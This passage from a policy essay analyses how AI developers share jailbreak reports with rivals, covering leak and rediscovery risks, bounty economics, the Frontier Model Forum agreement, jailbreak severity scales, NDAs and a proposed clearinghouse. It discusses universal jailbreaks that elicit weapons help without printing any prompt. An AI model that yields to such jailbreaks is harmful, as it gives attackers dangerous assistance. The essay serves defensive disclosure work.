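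That pattern may partly reflect how the researchers collected the data. They could see duplicates only until the vendor published a fix, so any duplicates of a flaw fixed in three weeks had to appear within those three weeks. RAND's figures suggest the opposite pattern. If its rediscoveries were spread evenly over the year, about 1.4% of flaws would be rediscovered within 90 days, but RAND measured 0.87%. On those figures, a warning that led to a fix within a month would prevent nearly all the harm.

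### When rivals cannot or will not fix it

If neither rival fixes the jailbreak, a warning can only do harm in this example, because it adds a chance of a leak without reducing exposure. A rival might not fix it because it has released its model for download and can't recall the copies, because it decides a new classifier would block too many harmless requests, or because it has nobody with time to build one.

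The example slightly understates the value of these warnings. B could search its records for people who had already used the technique, or watch for accounts that start to, even if it couldn't block the technique reliably. This helps less against an attacker who needs only one answer and may get it before B reacts.

Models that nobody can fix also make leaks more harmful. Suppose company D has released a model for download, and the jailbreak works on it with probability 0.9. A gains nothing by telling D, but a leak from B or C would expose 1.8 models on average instead of 0.9. This halves the highest acceptable chance of a leak, to about 0.09. The more downloadable models a jailbreak works on, the more A should worry about leaks.

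### Leaks

Some data support the fear of leaks. *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012) compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster, and the risk of a first attack was higher.

This is good evidence against posting a working jailbreak in public, but sharing it privately with two competitors is much less risky. In the basic example, B and C would each have to leak almost one in ten such warnings before silence became the better choice. Their safety staff don't want to help people attack their own models. CERT/CC mentioned no leak after its 2025 warnings to seven AI companies, but one case isn't enough to estimate a leak rate, and nobody seems to have measured one for warnings between AI companies.

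The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each company independently has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 4% with two companies and about 13% with seven. Whether the extra five are worth telling depends on how likely the jailbreak is to work on their models and whether they would fix it.

A recipient can also leak a flaw by accident. Ransbotham and colleagues worried that attackers would work out hidden flaws by studying the filters that intermediaries sent to their customers. A classifier is probably harder to study, because it runs on the company's own servers and an attacker can only send it prompts and see what it blocks.

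### Dangerous content

Unlike an ordinary software report, a jailbreak report can contain detailed answers about weapons. That is a good reason to keep the answers out of circulation, but B needs only the technique, which it can try with its own test questions.

Removing the answers doesn't make the report safe, because a universal jailbreak works on any question the reader asks. The danger of the technique therefore seems to me a better argument for confidentiality than the text of the answers. But that danger also makes silence more harmful, since an attacker who rediscovers the technique can use it on B's unprotected model. If severity multiplied the harm from leaks and from rediscovery by the same factor, the limit in the example would stay at 0.18.

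The case for secrecy depends on leaks doing more harm than rediscovery. They usually do, because a rediscovery may equip one attacker while a leak could equip everyone who reads a forum. If a leak did 50 times as much harm, sharing would stop being worthwhile once it raised the chance of a leak by about 0.004, and sharing with even a careful rival might raise it by more. The right multiple for biological weapons is very uncertain. Few people have both the skill and the wish to build one. An attacker who rediscovers the jailbreak could be one of them, but a leak would reach the others too.

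### Paying for a rival's protection

If company A pays for a bounty program and shares the results, its competitor B benefits without paying. If A expects this, it might offer smaller rewards, and B might close its own program and wait for A's reports. In Kannan and Telang's model, the best reward falls as people report more flaws for free. B would have a similar reason to pay less if it received A's warnings for free.

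Suppose vendors A and B would each gain $60,000 from learning of a jailbreak that costs $50,000 to find. If they keep reports secret, each runs its own search, and they spend $100,000 in total to find the same jailbreak. If they share reports, one search is enough, but each would prefer the other to pay for it. They might both wait, in which case nobody finds the jailbreak.

Secrecy keeps each company from waiting for the other to pay, because both have to pay. It fails when the search costs more than either would gain. If a search costs $100,000, neither company would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $120,000. The hardest jailbreaks to find are the most likely to go unfunded for this reason, and they are also the ones for which a shared bounty would make the most sense.

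Sharing reports probably weakens A's incentive to pay bounties less than the example suggests. A fixes its own product before anyone else hears of the flaw, and it keeps the reputation for having found it. It also benefits from a rival's safety, because a serious attack with help from B's model could bring new restrictions on A as well. A might still stop paying when others benefit for free, especially if it is under pressure to cut costs.

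Kannan and Telang's publicly funded coordinator would remove the difficulty because taxpayers would pay for the search and every vendor would get the warning. CERT/CC comes closest to this, but it pays no rewards, so it depends on finders who are willing to work unpaid or whom someone else has already paid and allowed to share their findings.

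## Proposals and channels for passing reports between vendors

A finder who hasn't signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) can report a jailbreak to CERT/CC, the coordination center that warned seven AI companies in 2025. If she is under a lab's NDA, other companies learn of her technique only if the lab passes it on or the contract lets her share it. Since 2025, researchers and companies have proposed or built several ways to pass reports between vendors. We can compare them by who has to send a report, who receives it, how fast it arrives and whether the finder is free to speak.

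### One report for every affected developer

In March 2025, Longpre and others proposed a system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models. It combined a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a shared channel for sending reports to all affected developers. Ines, the hypothetical researcher, would write one report and not have to find a contact at each company.

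Part of this system now exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released in July 2026. It sends a finder's report directly into CERT/CC's process, but developers can ignore the report, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage. Both have a stake in the subject because Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

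Legal protection seems to have advanced less. Anyone who probes a model for harmful answers breaks the developer's usage policy. Companies often promise not to pursue good-faith security researchers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these promises clearly cover this work, because security programs often exclude jailbreaks. Finders therefore take a legal risk if they test outside a bounty, and those who join one to get permission to test give up the freedom to talk about what they find.

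### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Six large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit. In March 2025 all of the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists jailbreaks among the flaws that members may share. The agreement also covers information about threats, such as likely attackers, and about dangerous capabilities of the models.

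The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. If Anthropic sent Google a jailbreak, Google could test Gemini against it, improve its defenses or train a model on synthetic examples of the attack. Google presumably could not use the report in its advertising, which should reassure a company that hesitates to tell a competitor how its product failed.

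The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks through its channel. In May the Forum credited the first year of sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it did not give the number of jailbreaks, how long they took to arrive or an example of a fix. It has not revealed whether any came from a bounty. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't examine how the Forum enforces it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. That seems a modest request, since an annual count would not give away any techniques.

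Before the agreement existed, the Forum also helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. The announcement doesn't name the jailbreaks, but they may have included the 2024 many-shot technique. If so, someone other than Anthropic has partly confirmed that Anthropic briefed its rivals.

The agreement leaves out many vendors. Of the eight services in CERT/CC's 2025 note, five belonged to Forum members, while DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's service did not. Moonshot AI, whose model Anthropic tested during the Fable 5 dispute, is also outside. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May 2026 it was still working on this. Leaving out the makers of downloadable models matters relatively little, since they can't recall the copies. Leaving out xAI matters more, since it runs Grok as a service and could add a filter. The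 homework firm from the hypothetical case receives no reports unless B passes them on.

If A and B are both members of the Forum, A can send B what it learned from Ines. Her NDA doesn't prevent this, because Anthropic's bounty terms give the company broad rights to share participants' data. A jailbreak bought under an NDA may therefore reach a rival. But A doesn't have to send it, the Forum has published no deadline for doing so, and Ines has no role in the exchange. She may never find out whether anyone warned B, so she can't judge whether to ask for permission to do it herself.

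### Scales for rating jailbreaks

A company that shares only its most serious jailbreaks needs a way to rate their severity. At the start of July 2026, after the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said the scale was meant to let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms.

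The scale has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rater may raise the result if the total seems to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

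Anthropic illustrates that last rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use the jailbreak is, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The same behavior would have received a higher rating in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite extreme, a publicly shared prompt that switched off safety behavior across many offensive tasks and was rated CJS-4.

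Other vendors' models affect a score only as part of the baseline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* quotes an earlier version of the criteria, in which capability gain is low if weaker AI models can do the same thing. Anthropic made the same argument about Fable 5. A jailbreak of A's model therefore matters less if B's model gives the same help without one. But if B's model gives that help only when someone uses the same jailbreak, B has a problem too, and no axis measures it. Anthropic's list of grounds for raising the level doesn't include transfer, but the list is open-ended, so a rater could still raise the level for that reason.

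Mozilla's 0DIN has a formula that does count other vendors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* combines four fractions:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors affected + 0.15 × models affected + 0.3 × subjects it works on + 0.3 × fidelity of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The same jailbreak would score 5.2 if it affected one vendor and two models. A quarter of the weight depends on judgment, but unlike Anthropic's draft, the formula gives the rater a reason to try the technique on several companies' models before scoring it.

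The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four similar ratings, each from 0 to 3. The Forum was taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advised people not to rely on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

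The Forum's version seems to treat secrecy differently from Anthropic's draft. The draft scores a confidential jailbreak zero for discoverability, so an NDA can lower its rating. In the Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, a zero for ease of discovery means that an attacker would need a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find the technique. An NDA doesn't change those requirements. The Forum's score is therefore a better measure of the danger to B, which depends on how hard the jailbreak is to rediscover. None of the four ratings that Tom's Hardware describes counts the number of vendors affected.

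Resilient Cyber objects to letting AI companies own such a scale, because people would doubt their ratings just as they would doubt software vendors who scored their own flaws. It prefers a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. The writer is a founding member of that OWASP project and acknowledges the bias. The objection is especially strong for warnings between companies. If company A rates a jailbreak of its own model as minor, it has a reason not to tell company B, and B can't dispute a rating it hasn't seen.

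### Anthropic's unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks

Along with the draft scale, Anthropic launched a HackerOne program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the program explicitly allows them to report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

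This arrangement gives people who find jailbreaks the most freedom to speak of any that a lab is known to offer. It resembles Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for ordinary security flaws, which encourages anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each company. If Ines found a cyber jailbreak that worked on both Fable 5 and B's model, she could tell B the same day, whereas she would need Anthropic's consent to share a biology jailbreak she found in the paid program.

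Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic to show that it had a credible process, just after the government forced Fable 5 offline over a cyber jailbreak. The timing fits, but the danger of the subject could also explain the difference, since a leaked biology jailbreak could do more irreversible harm. Money may matter too, because a company has more leverage to ask for silence when it pays $35,000 than when it pays nothing.

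The program weakens one possible defense of the biology NDA. Anthropic evidently believes it can handle cyber jailbreaks safely even if finders tell competitors, and a competitor's biosecurity staff should be at least as careful as its cybersecurity staff. However, the program probably doesn't attract the hardest jailbreaks, because it offers no reward.

### OpenAI's policy on flaws in other companies' products

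OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other parties' open-source and commercial software. A security engineer checks each finding, and OpenAI then reports it privately to the vendor. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publication and usually waits for the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. It may also tell government bodies and emergency response teams without asking the vendor.

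The policy doesn't mention jailbreaks or AI models, but it covers problems that OpenAI discovers while using other companies' "software and systems", which arguably include a rival's chatbot. OpenAI could therefore apply the policy to a jailbreak its own staff found in Claude. It is harder to apply to a report that Ines made in OpenAI's biology program, because she would have discovered the jailbreak, and OpenAI would know that it worked on Claude only if she said so or OpenAI's staff tried it. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy, and the policy gives nobody a right to a warning.

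OpenAI can go public if another company fails to act on a flaw, but a bounty participant who finds a jailbreak in OpenAI's models is bound by an NDA covering her findings, even if OpenAI is slow to fix it. She can't tell another vendor privately either, and a software vendor's argument that jailbreaks are easier to misuse wouldn't explain that restriction.

### What the law adds

The Frontier Model Forum describes laws and orders that may require a company to report incidents meeting defined criteria to a designated government authority. Near misses and early warnings will often fall below that threshold, and the Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits them better. A jailbreak that a friendly researcher found and nobody misused is much closer to a near miss. Even if A had to report it, B would learn of it only if the authority passed it on. Neither the Forum's brief nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave's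 essay mentions any law that requires a developer to warn a competitor, although both would have good reason to.

The law may discourage such warnings. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee on June 4, 2026 that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, so the Forum's lawyers worked on the agreement before anyone signed it. Export controls could matter when an American company wants to warn a foreign one, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls against Anthropic.

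B may also prefer not to know about a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's records of its models' risks could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Once A has warned B, B can no longer claim that it didn't know. This gives a badly prepared company a reason to leave reports unanswered, and may be one reason 0DIN lets vendors choose whether to receive the full details. B's potential liability would be a poor reason for A to keep quiet, because B's customers are better off if B must either fix the problem or be liable for it.

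The routes that already exist compare as follows:

| Route | Who has to send the report | Who receives it | How fast | Is the finder free to speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI and CERT/CC | Nobody; the finder chooses to | Vendors that CERT/CC believes are affected | Usually 45 days from first contact to publication | Yes, unless she has signed an NDA |
| Forum agreement | Nobody | Six member companies | No published deadline | She has no part in it |
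| Anthropic's cyber program | Nobody; the finder chooses to | Anthropic and any vendor she tells | When she chooses | Yes, after agreeing when to publish |
| OpenAI's outbound policy | OpenAI, under a policy it can change | The product's maker, sometimes public bodies | No fixed deadline | OpenAI is the finder |
| Incident reports required by law | The company | A public authority | Within a set period | Depends on her contract |

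None of these routes makes company A tell company B.

### Rewriting the NDA

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but narrowing them. They would still cover harmful answers and full prompts. After a fix or a reasonable period, the finder could describe her work in general terms. She could also tell government institutions and report a jailbreak to other labs whose models it affects.

The exception for other labs won't help much unless it overrides the ban on sharing prompts, because B's engineers need the prompt to reproduce the attack. B would also need some duty to keep the prompt secret, since it isn't a party to Ines's contract with A. A could let her share the prompt only with companies that have accepted rules like the Forum's, but that would leave out xAI and Mistral. It could instead ask B to sign a short confidentiality agreement first, which would work with any vendor but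 add a delay of perhaps a few days.

An NDA that expires is easier to write, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave regret that AI labs did not adopt the time limits of coordinated disclosure. But B would have to wait until the NDA expired, and Ines could then tell anyone, including people who would misuse the technique.

We can estimate the risk of waiting with the earlier invented example of one jailbreak and two rivals, B and C. Attackers have a 0.2 chance of rediscovering the jailbreak within a year, and B and C take a month to fix it after a warning. The table gives the expected number of rivals that an attacker could exploit during the year, ignoring leaks.

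| Rule | Every finder warns B and C | Half of finders do | Every finder does, but 60% of rediscoveries come in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDA never ends | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Finder may tell rivals after three months | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Finder may tell rivals at once | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Company A must tell rivals at once | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.11 |

If rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, a three-month wait prevents two-thirds of the exposure and immediate permission prevents over 90% of it. If half of the finders never use their permission, both rules lose half their benefit, and only a duty on company A keeps its full effect. If most rediscoveries come early, the rules differ much less. The table leaves out the possible harm from public posts after an NDA expires, so it makes the second rule look better than it is.

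Finders may have good reasons to stay silent. Ines may not know that her technique works on B's model, and she earns nothing by telling B unless B pays for it. She may also get no answer. Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools and found no place to describe a technique and no promise that anyone would respond.

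A duty on company A would avoid most of these problems, since A can test the jailbreak on other models (with their owners' permission) and knows whom to contact. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to share jailbreak data routinely but do not propose an obligation. A company that wants to keep control could make a smaller promise, to answer requests for consent within two weeks and treat its own silence as permission. That would take very little effort and would remove the worst feature of the current terms, that Ines can wait indefinitely for a reply.

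### An independent clearinghouse

In the medium term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to take over much of this work. It would check who the finders are, accept their jailbreaks year-round and grade them by a common standard. It would then notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited time for fixes before the finder could publish. It would also pay bounties with money from participating labs and publish how long each company takes to fix its models.

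In principle, the clearinghouse does better than any existing route on all four questions. It would have to send the report to every affected lab at the same time, the embargo would set the timeline, and the finder could eventually speak publicly. CERT/CC has already done something similar for ordinary jailbreaks.

A universal biology jailbreak would be a harder case, because a leak would do much more harm. The clearinghouse could notify only the labs whose models it had tested and found vulnerable, and withhold the prompt from any lab that could not fix the problem. Someone would have to make these decisions quickly and under pressure from the companies left out.

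Labs might also object if the clearinghouse told the government about a jailbreak at the same moment it told them. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes over Fable 5, and a company that remembers this may prefer to buy jailbreaks privately, under an NDA, and decide for itself what to pass on. The clearinghouse could give vendors a few days' head start unless someone was already using the technique, but officials might not accept that.

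Shared funding would solve part of the problem of paying for searches. If two vendors would each gain $60,000 from a $100,000 search, each would come out $10,000 ahead by splitting the cost. But a third vendor could refuse to contribute and still receive every warning that affected its model. Cutting it off would be fair to the vendors that paid but would leave its customers exposed, and public funding would avoid having to make that choice.
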